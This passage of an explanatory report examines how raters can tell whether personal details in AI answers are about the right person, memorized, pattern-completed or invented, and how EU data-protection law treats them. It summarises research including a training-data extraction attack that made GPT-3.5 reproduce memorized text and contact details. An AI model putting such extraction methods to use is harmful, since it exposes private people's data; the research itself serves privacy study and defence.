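Llama scored higher than Tulu on the old measure but lower on the new one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept the individual facts correct, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each person. In automated scoring, a larger Llama model did little better than the small one.

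The fact-checkers had much better conditions than most raters, because they saw the Wikipedia pages of everyone with the name and knew that some biographies mixed people up. When two of them judged the same text, they agreed on the number of people it described in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They agreed 74% to 85% of the time on whether a particular fact was supported, unsupported or irrelevant. These rates come from only ten texts per model, but they suggest that readers can often tell how many people a text describes, and that matching each fact to the right person is harder.

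D-FActScore has limits as a guide to harm. Suppose an answer about N. contains ten facts, and all are true of N. except the fine, which belongs to a namesake. The answer scores 90%, although that one error could ruin N.'s practice. If six of the ten facts came from the namesake, D-FActScore would score the answer against the namesake and count N.'s own details as mistakes, because it uses whichever person fits the text best, even if the user asked about someone else. It also needs a page for each candidate. Chiang and Lee point out that checking facts about a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia entry would first require matching a LinkedIn profile to the right academic papers, and a small-town dentist would probably pose the same problem.

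The best-known legal complaint about a merged biography concerns Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran who runs The Aerospace Professor Company and is an adjunct professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, according to BCLP's *AI and Your Business Libel Risks*. In July 2023 he sued Microsoft in federal court in Maryland, claiming that Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, whom a US court had convicted after he tried to join the Taliban. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* puts the claim at $25 million, and Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* records that the plaintiff also wanted Bing to remove the false information "in perpetuity".

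The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a legal blog post, adds to the evidence in the complaint by reproducing the result of its author's own search for the professor's name. The text introduced The Aerospace Professor, then described a guilty plea for seditious conspiracy and an eighteen-year prison sentence. Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations* quotes the blogger as saying he knew of no other website that connected the two men.

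A rater who checked Bing's text one fact at a time would have found good support for both the professorship and the prison sentence. To catch the error, the rater would have had to look for a source that gave both facts about one man, which nobody could have found. The spelling would not have helped much, because Bing's text called the professor "Jeffrey", like the convicted man. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* uses the case as its example of accurate facts that become false in combination. Haynes Boone counts only a handful of reported cases about defamation by AI, most of them settled or unresolved, so courts have given little guidance on such mergers.

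### Newer models and shared names

Chiang and Lee's experiment used models from 2023, and current ones may well merge people less often. Some tests from 2026 bear on the related question of whether a model can serve as the checker and tell the rater whom an answer is about.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked three models whether they recognised the names of public figures and of invented people. The models recognised nearly all the public figures, including the less famous ones. But two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to know a specific person behind 14% to 20% of the invented names. Given 100 names, ten of public figures and 90 invented, such a model would correctly recognise about ten people and claim to know another 13 to 18 who were invented. Some of the invented names may belong to real people, but these are unlikely to be people a model would know.

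Models handle shared names better when they decline to answer. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent checked whether names in other languages matched the English names that a program had paired them with. It mostly withheld a verdict when several people or places shared a name. When it did give one, its few disagreements with the reference answers mostly involved namesakes, such as two villages with the same name, where it should also have withheld a verdict.

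Even a model with plenty of information has to determine whether two entries describe the same person. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), people reviewed how software merged and separated entries that language models had produced. One example involves two noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart. A date is enough to tell them apart, but it would not distinguish two living dentists with the same name and about the same age.

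*mimeo* (2026) is a program that collects an expert's published work for use by AI agents. Before it gathers anything, it runs a web search and asks a language model whether the name could mean more than one notable person. If so, the user has to choose which one is meant, or the program stops if no user is present.

An assistant could likewise ask which Michael Smith the user means. ChatGPT's separate biographies avoided most false mergers, but for private people that approach would disclose details about two or three strangers to a user who wanted to know about one. Asking avoids that disclosure but delays the answer, and a rater who has not noticed that the name is ambiguous may well rank the question below a confident answer about the wrong Michael Smith.

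## Where the details came from: copying, pattern or invention

Even if N. is the only dentist who fits the answer, the rater cannot tell whether the model copied N.'s contact details, worked them out or made them up. Several research teams have studied this by comparing what models write with the text they learned from. Depending on the study, between under 1% and over 80% of the output that looks like personal information matches real text.

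### Three routes to the same address

The answer might give an email address made up of N.'s first name, a full stop and N.'s surname, followed by @ and the practice's domain. As with the phone number, the model may have memorized the address during training, followed a pattern it had seen in the receptionist's address, or invented all of it.

An address can be right or wrong whichever of these routes produced it. A memorized address can be out of date, or the source page may have had a typo. The model can also attach memorized text to the wrong person. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generated a news report about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and falsely blamed one of the victims of a 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. The murder and the shooting victim both appeared in its training data.

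A detail completed from a pattern is right if the practice follows that pattern and wrong if, say, an older colleague with the same name got the address first. An invented detail is nearly always wrong about the person named. For example, a random valid phone number in Montana's area code has about one chance in 7.92 million of being N.'s. A rater who knew that the number was right could therefore rule out a random draw, but would still not know whether the model had copied the number or completed a pattern.

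Many assistants can also look things up. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, describe systems that fetch documents from a database and pass them to the model before it answers. A phone number from such a document is a copy, but the model never memorized it, so removing the number from the training data would not stop the assistant from giving it out. The experiments below tested what models produce without looking anything up.

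### Copies that researchers confirmed

In an early large test, researchers had GPT-2 write 600,000 short passages, used statistical measures to pick 1,800 that were likely to contain copied text, and searched the web for each of them by hand. OpenAI then compared the 1,800 passages with the training data. The researchers counted 604 memorized passages, about one in three. Most were harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and error logs, but 32 contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals.

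The researchers had picked the most suspicious passages, so one in three is not the rate at which GPT-2 normally copies. The 604 copied passages are only 0.1% of everything the model wrote, but that figure is too low because nobody checked the other 598,200 passages. Some memorized text had disappeared from the web pages it came from, so a rater who searched for it could easily have taken it for an invention.

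Several of the same researchers later tested GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), they used an attack that made the model produce ordinary web text instead of conversational replies. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they built a nine-terabyte substitute from four public collections of text. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the substitute exactly. They chose this length because recent news articles, apart from quotations, shared no run longer than 25 tokens with an older collection, and they doubled that to be safe.

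A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so personal information needed a looser test. The researchers took 15,000 outputs, marked every string that looked like a contact detail, name or birthday, and searched for each one in their nine terabytes of data. They found a match in 16.9% of all outputs, and in 85.8% of those with at least one marked string. That works out to about 2,530 outputs with a match, out of about 2,950 with a marked string.

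The researchers describe these matches as actual personal information, as opposed to hallucinations. But a match shows only that the string occurs somewhere in the substitute text. A matched phone number may no longer work, or may not belong to the person the output names.

The lookup also missed copies. The researchers also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 online, whereas the nine terabytes contained only 70. So some of the personal-looking strings without a match were probably copies too.

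The opposite mistake is also possible, because a string of digits in the training data may not be a phone number. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a public collection of text used to train many open models. Their software flagged about 1.28 million strings as US phone numbers. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only about 278,000, roughly one in five, were phone numbers. Part numbers and book numbers can have the same format, and so can 2147483647, a constant in computer programming, which begins with the Dallas area code. A model could copy such a string exactly and still present it as N.'s mobile number.

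### Strings that match nothing

Makhlouf and colleagues got a very different result with smaller models. They tested seven open models trained on the Pile, which includes emails that employees of the energy company Enron sent and received. These emails are full of real contact details. The researchers listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occurred in both the original Enron collection and the Pile's version of it. They then collected 315,000 outputs in 63 runs. For each run, they counted the distinct strings with the format of a contact detail and the verified values, meaning those strings that were also on their list.

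In one setting, the model GPT-Neo-1.3B generated an average of 1,632 distinct email-like strings per run, of which 27 were on the list. It also generated 939 phone-like strings, of which 15 were on the list. More than 98% of the strings of each type had no match.

Fifteen matches is still far more than chance would produce. A model picking 939 numbers at random from the 1,787 million that US phone companies hold would match a number on the list about once in 70 runs. This rules out purely random digits, but the model could have followed a pattern instead of copying. A model that has learned the first six digits of a company's phone numbers has only 10,000 possible endings to choose from. If 2,000 of those endings occur in the training data, one guess in five will match a real number that the model did not copy. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a verified email address may likewise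 come from a common format such as first.last@enron.com, but they count it as leaked either way because it exposes a real person's contact detail.

The share of verified values depends heavily on the model and on the prompt:

| Model | Kind of prompt | Distinct email-like strings per run | Verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | No text from any real email | 379 | 1 | 0.3% |
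| Pythia, 1.4 billion | No text from any real email | 6,382 | 263 | 4.1% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | No text from any real email | 4,963 | 374 | 7.5% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | A sentence that invites a contact detail | 1,632 | 27 | 1.7% |

Larger models produced more real addresses, and a larger share of the addresses they produced was real. The Pythia models are the best evidence for this because they have the same design, were trained on the same data in the same order, and differ only in size. When prompts contained no text from any real email, a roughly ninefold increase in size, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, raised the number of verified addresses per run from 6 to 263.

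Repetition in the training data mattered at least as much. Across all 63 runs, the models reproduced three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred only once and 1,191 (27%) of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more. The rate hardly changed up to about 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, with the rate rising from 1.4% for numbers that occurred once to 26.3% for those that occurred at least 46 times.

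A model is more likely to memorize details that occur many times in its training data, but some of those details are private. If N. advertises a number in a hundred online directories, the model will probably reproduce it, and nobody will mind. However, an email signature recurs in every message and every quoted reply, so one long correspondence may contain a private mobile number 50 times. GPT-2 memorized some random strings that each occurred in only one document, including one that occurred there just ten times.

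### Why the rates don't give a rater a starting point

The figures from GPT-3.5 suggest that most phone numbers a rater sees next to a name, like the one next to N.'s, are real, while those from GPT-Neo suggest that hardly any are. GPT-3.5 is a much more capable model, which may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also measured different things.

Nasr and colleagues counted outputs, and an output needed only one match to count, even if its other strings matched nothing. Makhlouf and colleagues counted distinct strings, so an address the model wrote 20 times in a run counted once. Imagine 40 outputs with one address each. Half repeat the same memorized address, and the other half contain 20 different invented ones. Then 50% of the outputs contain a real address, but only one of the 21 distinct addresses, or about 5%, is real.

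The reference data differed as well. Nasr and colleagues compared outputs with text from all over the web, whereas Makhlouf and colleagues checked only for Enron contact details. They counted a real address from any other part of the Pile as unverified, so their figure is a lower bound. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, including repeats. Nasr and colleagues calculated from their own results that, with only 200 gigabytes of reference text instead of nine terabytes, they would have found less than 20% of the copies they did find.

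Neither team tested ordinary conversations. The high rate for GPT-3.5 comes from an attack designed to extract training data. With a simpler prompt, under which the model kept behaving like a chatbot, only 0.02% of its output tokens were in copied passages of 50 tokens or more. The attack raised that rate about 150-fold. The prompts for GPT-Neo were milder, but the model had not been trained as an assistant and had learned from data unusually rich in contact details.

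A rater therefore has no stable base rate. Makhlouf and colleagues' study used one reference list and one way of counting, yet the share of real addresses still varied 25-fold between models. A rater usually doesn't know the size of the model behind an answer or how often N.'s number occurs in its training data.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

Matching a string to the training data shows that it is real, but not that the model remembered it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most apparent leaks of contact details are really completed patterns, and that the prompt supplies the pattern. They measured how much of the answer the prompt already contains. If s is the string the model should produce and p is the prompt, the overlap is

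c(s, p) = length of the longest run of characters that s and p share / length of s

Suppose a web page lists N.'s fax number as 406-555-0142 and then the phone number as 406-555-0143. A researcher gives the model the page up to the phone number and checks whether the model produces that number. The two numbers share their first nine digits, so the overlap is 0.9. A model that has never seen the page could get the phone number right by copying the fax number and adding one to the last digit.

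Luo and colleagues tested three models on contact details from their training data in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number and checked whether it produced the rest. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers right. The average overlap between the preceding text and the email address was 0.90 for addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate dropped to nearly zero in every language.

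They also tried contact details that were not in the models' training data, and the models could reconstruct these too when the cue was strong enough. The probability that a model gave to the correct string rose with the overlap in much the same way for seen and unseen details. This is good evidence for pattern completion, because a model cannot have memorized details it was not trained on.

In another test, the prompt contained information about the person, such as a name, but not the original page. About 80% of the email addresses that the models recovered were at Gmail, and most consisted of the person's name in a common format. For languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the prompt spelled the name in Latin letters. A few Russian phone numbers seemed to be exceptions, but the email address in the prompt contained the same digits.

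The paper concludes that earlier studies overestimated how much personal information models memorize. That is probably right for studies that gave the model a name and counted every correct address as a leak, but it is less convincing about memorization in general. Even when given a strong cue, a model may have memorized an address that it could also have worked out, so the test cannot show where the address came from.

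Their own results also contain some leaks without any cue. When prompts asked only for a list of contact details, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Luo and colleagues call this negligible because it was less than 0.3% of what the model wrote, and because many outputs were general addresses, such as a company's information desk. A low rate does not protect the people whose numbers the model does give out, although some of the phone numbers may have matched by coincidence.

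The effect of repetition in the Enron data is harder to explain by patterns alone. If the models had merely guessed phone numbers from a company's usual opening digits, it should have made little difference how often a particular number occurred. The models reproduced 1.4% of the numbers that occurred only once. If all of those were lucky guesses, guessing at the same rate would account for about 20 of the 375 numbers reproduced from the most repeated group. Memorization would be the obvious explanation for the other 355 or so. This estimate is rough, because the models may also learn which opening digits are most likely from the most repeated numbers.

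Long random strings are the clearest evidence of copying. Nasr and colleagues extracted an exact bitcoin address and web addresses containing random characters, which no naming convention could have produced. Models evidently both copy details and generate them from patterns, and the two are hardest to tell apart in short, regular strings such as email addresses.

The overlap between the question and the answer is one of the few clues to a string's origin that a rater may be able to see. If the user's question already contained N.'s full name and the practice's website, the model needed little more to construct a plausible address. If the answer contains a mobile number that nothing in the question hints at, the model probably didn't derive it from a pattern in the prompt, but the rater still has to decide whether the model memorized the number or invented it.

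### Contact details that are half right

A model can also take part of a string from memory or a pattern and invent the rest. Subramani and colleagues tested the Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) that they had found in the Pile and checked by hand. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

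For email addresses alone, the larger model's rate was 19.6%, far above the 1.08% that Luo and colleagues found with a similar test on a model nearly twice as large. The models had different training data, and Luo and colleagues covered many more languages. Subramani and colleagues also did not control for cues, so the text before an address may have revealed part of it.

The partly correct addresses are more useful for understanding what a rater sees. Judging from the percentages in the paper, the larger model got the whole email address right in about 42 of 214 cases, the part before the @ sign right in 56, and the domain right in 66. So about 38 addresses had one half right and the other wrong, nearly as many as were fully correct.

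Email sent to a half-right address may reach a namesake of N.'s, as may email sent to an invented address. If only the domain is right, it may reach one of N.'s colleagues. A rater who checked only the correct half would probably conclude that the whole address was real.

The model got the area code right for 12 of the 61 ordinary phone numbers in the test (19.7%) and the whole number right for two (3.3%). Subramani and colleagues treat a correct area code as a privacy risk in itself, because it can reveal roughly where somebody lives. It is also misleading for a rater, because a number with the right area code for N.'s town looks more credible than a random one. In this test, most numbers with the right area code were wrong in the remaining digits.

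### Text that a chat model has stored but rarely repeats

A chat model can memorize text and hardly ever repeat it. If a rater asks again for N.'s number and gets different digits, the model may still have memorized the first number it gave.

Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that their attack had extracted from GPT-3.5. The model had written these passages out word for word, so they knew it had memorized them. They then gave it each passage without the last 50 tokens and let it continue. It completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly and came within about five tokens on another 4%. A closely related model with less chatbot training completed 75% exactly, or 84% counting those with small deviations.

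The researchers think the chat model's additional training, which uses human ratings, probably explains the difference. That training seems to have stopped the model from continuing such passages but not removed them from its memory. A developer who tests only the chat model could conclude that it has memorized very little. So a model's failure to repeat a number gives a rater only weak evidence that the number was invented.

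Developers have more evidence than raters, because they can see the probability the model assigned to each token. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data, and researchers have tried to use this to detect whether a passage was in that data. Luo and colleagues tested eight such methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a training passage above one that wasn't in the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most scores were between 0.50 and 0.60.

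Nasr and colleagues had better results with one of these methods on a different task, when they applied it to passages that GPT-3.5 had written itself. A long copied passage tends to stand out from freshly written text, whereas an email address with a common name in it looks predictable whether or not the model has seen it. Developers could probably use such a score to flag copied paragraphs for raters, but on this evidence it would not reliably show whether N.'s address came from the training data.

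### What a model guesses from a name

The experiments so far mostly concern contact details, which are correct only if every character matches. Many of the details an assistant might give about N., such as a native language or hair colour, are less specific, and a model can often guess them correctly without any information about the person.

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), an audit tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. It covers 50 features, from eye colour to criminal convictions. For each feature, the tool asks the model to complete several differently worded sentences about the person and records which values come up most often and how consistently.

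In the main study, 303 EU residents entered their names, chose features and judged whether guesses by OpenAI's GPT-4o were correct. They rated 45% of the top guesses as right. For 11 of the 50 features, the model was right at least 60% of the time. It did best on sex or gender (94%), then sexual orientation (about 83%), native language (78%), and eye and hair colour (both 74%). It did worst on height, date of birth and weight.

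Most of these features have few possible values, and some have one very common value, so a model can get them right without having information about the person. For example, seven of the eight participants who asked how many people they had killed said the answer was correct, presumably because it was zero.

Names explain part of the rest. The model's guesses were right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not. A first name also usually indicates a person's sex. Accuracy differed little between rare names (45.6%) and common ones (50.0%). If the model had mainly relied on memorized facts about individuals, it should have done better with rare names, because fewer people share them.

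There is also some evidence that the model relied on memory. Its guesses were right 60.8% of the time for features that participants had seen or posted online, but only 32.2% of the time for other features. This difference does not prove that the model had read their pages, because people may be more likely to post facts that are easy to guess, such as their gender.

The researchers point out that GPT-4o was also fairly accurate for less common values such as blue eyes, which would be surprising if it always guessed the most common one. But this accuracy could also come from the tool's design. To make the test work with commercial models, the researchers gave the model the first two characters of the true value along with 20 random pairs of characters. For somebody with blue eyes, one of the pairs would have been "bl". Such a hint can help a lot when there are only a handful of eye colours,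 but it would help much less with a ten-digit phone number.

Staufer and Morehouse also ran their test on eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, with the names of 100 famous and 100 invented people. Most of the models gave clearly more consistent answers about the famous people, as one would expect if they had memorized facts about them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a model's answers were right with how many of the true values it found, Grok-3 scored 0.54, GPT-5 scored 0.47, and two small open models scored below 0.2. The real people in the test were all celebrities and the models now have newer successors, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would give correct details about someone like a small-town dentist.

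Consistency was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. When asked for a phone number, many models kept returning "+1", the country code for the United States and Canada. Many also repeatedly described people as ambidextrous. A rater who regenerated an answer several times and always got the same detail might take it for a stored fact, although it could be the model's default.

Participants called only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, and only 5% of the correct ones. Most had asked about harmless features, and fewer than 3% looked up their phone number or a medical condition. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers and medical conditions were among the features respondents said they would worry about most if a model produced them, whether it had learned them or made them up.

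## Whether the person can be identified: the legal test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether a detail about N. is personal data depends on whether someone can identify N. Knowing whether a model copied, guessed or invented the detail does not settle this. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person (a human being, not a company). Recital 26, in the explanatory text before the articles, limits this to identification by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology.

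### What counts as identifying someone

The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. They split the definition of personal data into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

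Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The fine relates to N. through its content, because it describes N. The EDPB's example of effect is location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes but that also shows when each driver takes a break. A private phone number that an assistant presents as a helpline may also relate to its owner through its effect, because strangers will call. The EDPB does not discuss such a case, but it requires a concrete possibility that somebody will treat the person differently as a result, and the calls to Fernando seem to meet that condition.

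In the EDPB's sense, identifying somebody means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, so that one could treat them differently. This does not require a name. For example, if many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, a description that mentions the suit and the dog identifies that person.

The same can happen to N. if the assistant leaves out the name. Suppose the town has 12 dentists, and one dentist in ten took over the practice from a parent. If the answer mentions that N. did so, the chance that none of the other 11 did is

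0.9^11 = 31%

If the answer adds a second, unrelated detail that is also true of one dentist in ten, the chance that nobody else fits both is 0.99^11, or about 90%. Deleting the name may therefore do little to hide N.

Information can be anonymous even if there is some chance of identifying the person, as long as that chance is insignificant in practice. According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), this may be the case if identifying the person is impossible, illegal, or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. A web search is legal and takes little time, money or work. The EDPB counts it among the possible means of identification, along with hiring someone else to identify the person.

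The EDPB also warns against relying on people's lack of motivation to identify someone. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify somebody by accident. A rater therefore can't safely assume that nobody would bother to find out who a small-town dentist is. The chance of identification also tends to rise over time, as search tools improve and more information goes online, so a description that was anonymous when it was rated may become personal data later.

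### Whose knowledge counts

The CJEU has dealt several times with information that one organisation holds and another can connect with a person. *Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) concerned the IP addresses of people who visited German government websites. The government did not know who the visitors were, but their internet providers did. The EDPB cites the judgment for the rule that any way the law gives an organisation to obtain the missing information counts as a means reasonably likely to be used. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* describes the *Breyer* test as relative, because the result depends on the context and on who has the data.

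A mobile number without a name is a similar case. The phone company knows whose number it is, but a developer may have no lawful way to find out.

The court returned to the question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several of the people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, that the SRB had not told them about this.

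According to the CJEU's press summary of the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the court found that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But it also found that the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

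Many lawyers in the EU had assumed that coded data was personal data for everyone as long as somebody held the key. According to Mondaq's *It's nothing personal*, the judgment brings EU law closer to the approach of the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

The reader's skills can matter too. In *OC v Commission*, the CJEU had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. Press releases are meant for journalists, including investigative reporters who are better at research than the average person, so the court had to consider what such reporters could find out. If a rater fails to find N. in a minute, that doesn't show that a reporter with an afternoon to search would fail too.

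### Three readers of one answer

Suppose an assistant describes an unnamed dentist in N.'s town who took over a parent's practice and was once fined for false billing. A rater, a neighbour of N. and the company that trained the model all read this answer.

The rater has no search engine and knows nothing about the town, and so cannot tell whether the description fits one dentist or several. The answer is anonymous if judged only by the means the rater has.

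However, the legal test probably depends on what the AI's developer can find out, rather than on what the rater can. According to the EDPB, anyone who processes information on behalf of another organisation must judge whether it is personal data from that organisation's point of view. In one of its examples, a retailer sends customer records to an outside agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. A rater who works on a developer's instructions seems to be in the agency's position. The developer could forbid raters to look people up, but the EDPB gives a ban in a contract much less weight than a ban in law.

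The neighbour may know that only one dentist in town inherited a practice. If so, the neighbour can identify N. from the answer without searching, and may learn about the fine from it. The EDPB lists neighbours, friends and colleagues among the people whose knowledge can matter, although they often have limited access to the data. The neighbour's knowledge does not make the answer personal data if the neighbour will never see it and has no connection with anyone who will. This limit gives N. little protection, because people who ask an assistant about a dentist in a small town often live there.

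The company can search its training data for the town, the occupation and the fine. If the model copied the story from a news report that names N., the search will probably find that report. If the model invented the story, there is no report to find, but the company could still look up the town's dentists on the web. So the origin of the details affects how easily the company can identify N., though it makes no difference to the neighbour.

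The result also depends on what the answer contains:

| What the answer contains | Can the rater identify N.? | Can the neighbour? | Can the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, town and occupation | Yes, but without knowing whether N. exists | Yes | Yes, if N. exists |
| Town, occupation, inherited practice and fine | No | Yes, from local knowledge | Probably, if the model copied a page that names N. |
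| A mobile number and nothing else | No, except by calling it | Yes, if N. is in the neighbour's contacts | Yes, if the number appears next to N.'s name in the data |

The first row is the easiest to judge because a full name with a town and an occupation rarely fits more than one person. In the other two rows, the rater would need to know what other people know.

The developer may also have to take the neighbour into account, because it sends the answer to a user. The EDPB concludes from *EDPS v SRB* that information is personal data for a transfer, and indirectly for the sender, if the sender is reasonably likely to pass it on and cannot rule out that the recipient has the means to identify the person. A developer with millions of users can hardly rule out that one of them knows N.

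The EDPB offers organisations a simplified approach that ignores differences between readers. It can lead an organisation to treat information as personal data even when it is anonymous for some recipients, but it is more convenient and errs on the side of caution. A developer could give raters a similar instruction, for example to assume that some reader always has local knowledge. Raters could apply this fairly consistently, but they would also mark down many descriptions that nobody could connect with a person. Because the label would be a precaution, it would not show that somebody could identify N.

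### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to Article 4(1) as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data. Under the proposed wording, quoted in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" had such means.

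The second part would have changed the result in N.'s case. If the developer could not work out who the unnamed dentist was, it could have treated the answer as anonymous, even while sending it to a neighbour who would immediately recognise N.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the proposal went further than *EDPS v SRB* and would narrow the law's scope. They cited the court's view that impersonal data can become personal when somebody makes it available to a recipient who can identify the person. The National Law Review article argues that their reading does not fit the court's reasoning as a whole.

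By 20 February, the member states had dropped the new definition from a draft circulated among their governments, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also said in July that the reform should not change the existing definition.

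On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position keeps the definition of personal data and adds Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. The same data could be personal for one organisation and those working on its behalf, but not for an independent recipient without the means to identify anyone.

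The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb considers even this a narrowing of the definition. Noyb argues that pseudonyms such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal. This objection is serious for online tracking, which relies on such pseudonyms, but it matters less for an answer about N., because assistants usually name people or describe them in words.

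None of this is law yet, so the existing definition still applies. Negotiations can begin only once the Parliament has adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's newsletter dated 24 November.

### Whether the model itself holds personal data

Regulators and lawyers also disagree about whether a model contains personal data before anyone asks it a question. If it does, N. might be able to demand that the developer delete N.'s details from the model itself, not just block them in answers.

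In July 2024, the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, argued in a discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, summarises the paper and the reactions to it in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The authority distinguishes the model from the complete AI system that includes it, such as ChatGPT. Training breaks text into tokens and converts them into numbers that represent statistical relationships. The authority believes this removes references to specific individuals. Citing case law from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the authority also argues that successful extraction attacks do not prove that a model contains personal data. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position on models.

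Critics dispute this on several grounds. Some argue that a model stores personal data if people can probably extract it, especially when the fact appears widely online, like Donald Trump's birth date. Others compare a model to pseudonymised data, because somebody could combine scattered pieces of information from it to identify a person. A third group looks at whether the use of the information can affect people, regardless of its form. Many commentators find it hard to accept that personal data can come out of something that does not contain any.

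The Hamburg authority's argument about form is not very convincing under the EDPB's general test. The EDPB counts decryption among the means of identifying someone, so information can be personal data even when nobody can read it in its stored form. Nasr and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to reproduce long passages of its training text word for word, so training had not removed everything specific from those passages. An argument about effort would be stronger, because in their tests the same model rarely repeated training text when it behaved like a normal chatbot, and an attack aimed at one dentist's phone number might well take disproportionate work.

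A model can also produce a correct detail that it never stored, as Luo and colleagues found with email addresses, so the critics' last point goes too far in the other direction. In *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, Barczentewicz gives the example of a model that uses the seniority of a "John Smith's" job title to guess roughly when he was born, but accepts that models do store facts about people who appear often in the training data.

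Whether a model holds personal data may therefore differ from person to person. The same model could contain a president's birth date and nothing about N. Under an EDPB rule, an organisation whose dataset mixes personal and anonymous records must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the two parts separately. If the same rule applied to models, a few memorized phone numbers could bring an entire model under the GDPR, because a developer cannot readily sort a model's parameters by person.

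A rater judges the output, which can be personal data whichever side is right about the model. Even the Hamburg authority accepts that when an AI system's output contains personal data, the organisation responsible must respect people's rights over that data. An answer containing N.'s email address relates to N. whether the model stored the address or inferred it.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes a comparable approach to companies that infer someone's work email address from their name and employer. The Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin newsletter reports that CNIL guidance published in October 2026 allows this on the basis of legitimate interests, one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data, if the company has a genuine reason to contact the person. The GDPR applies to such a company even if it has no stored copy of the address, and by the same logic it applies to a developer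 whose model guesses the address without storing it.

Barczentewicz points out that personal data in an output can also come from the user. If a patient pastes N.'s mobile number into a request for help with a letter of complaint, and the assistant includes the number in the letter, the answer contains personal data even if the model stored nothing about N. Here the rater can see where the number came from, because the patient's request is on the screen.

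## Whether the statement is true, and why the law cares

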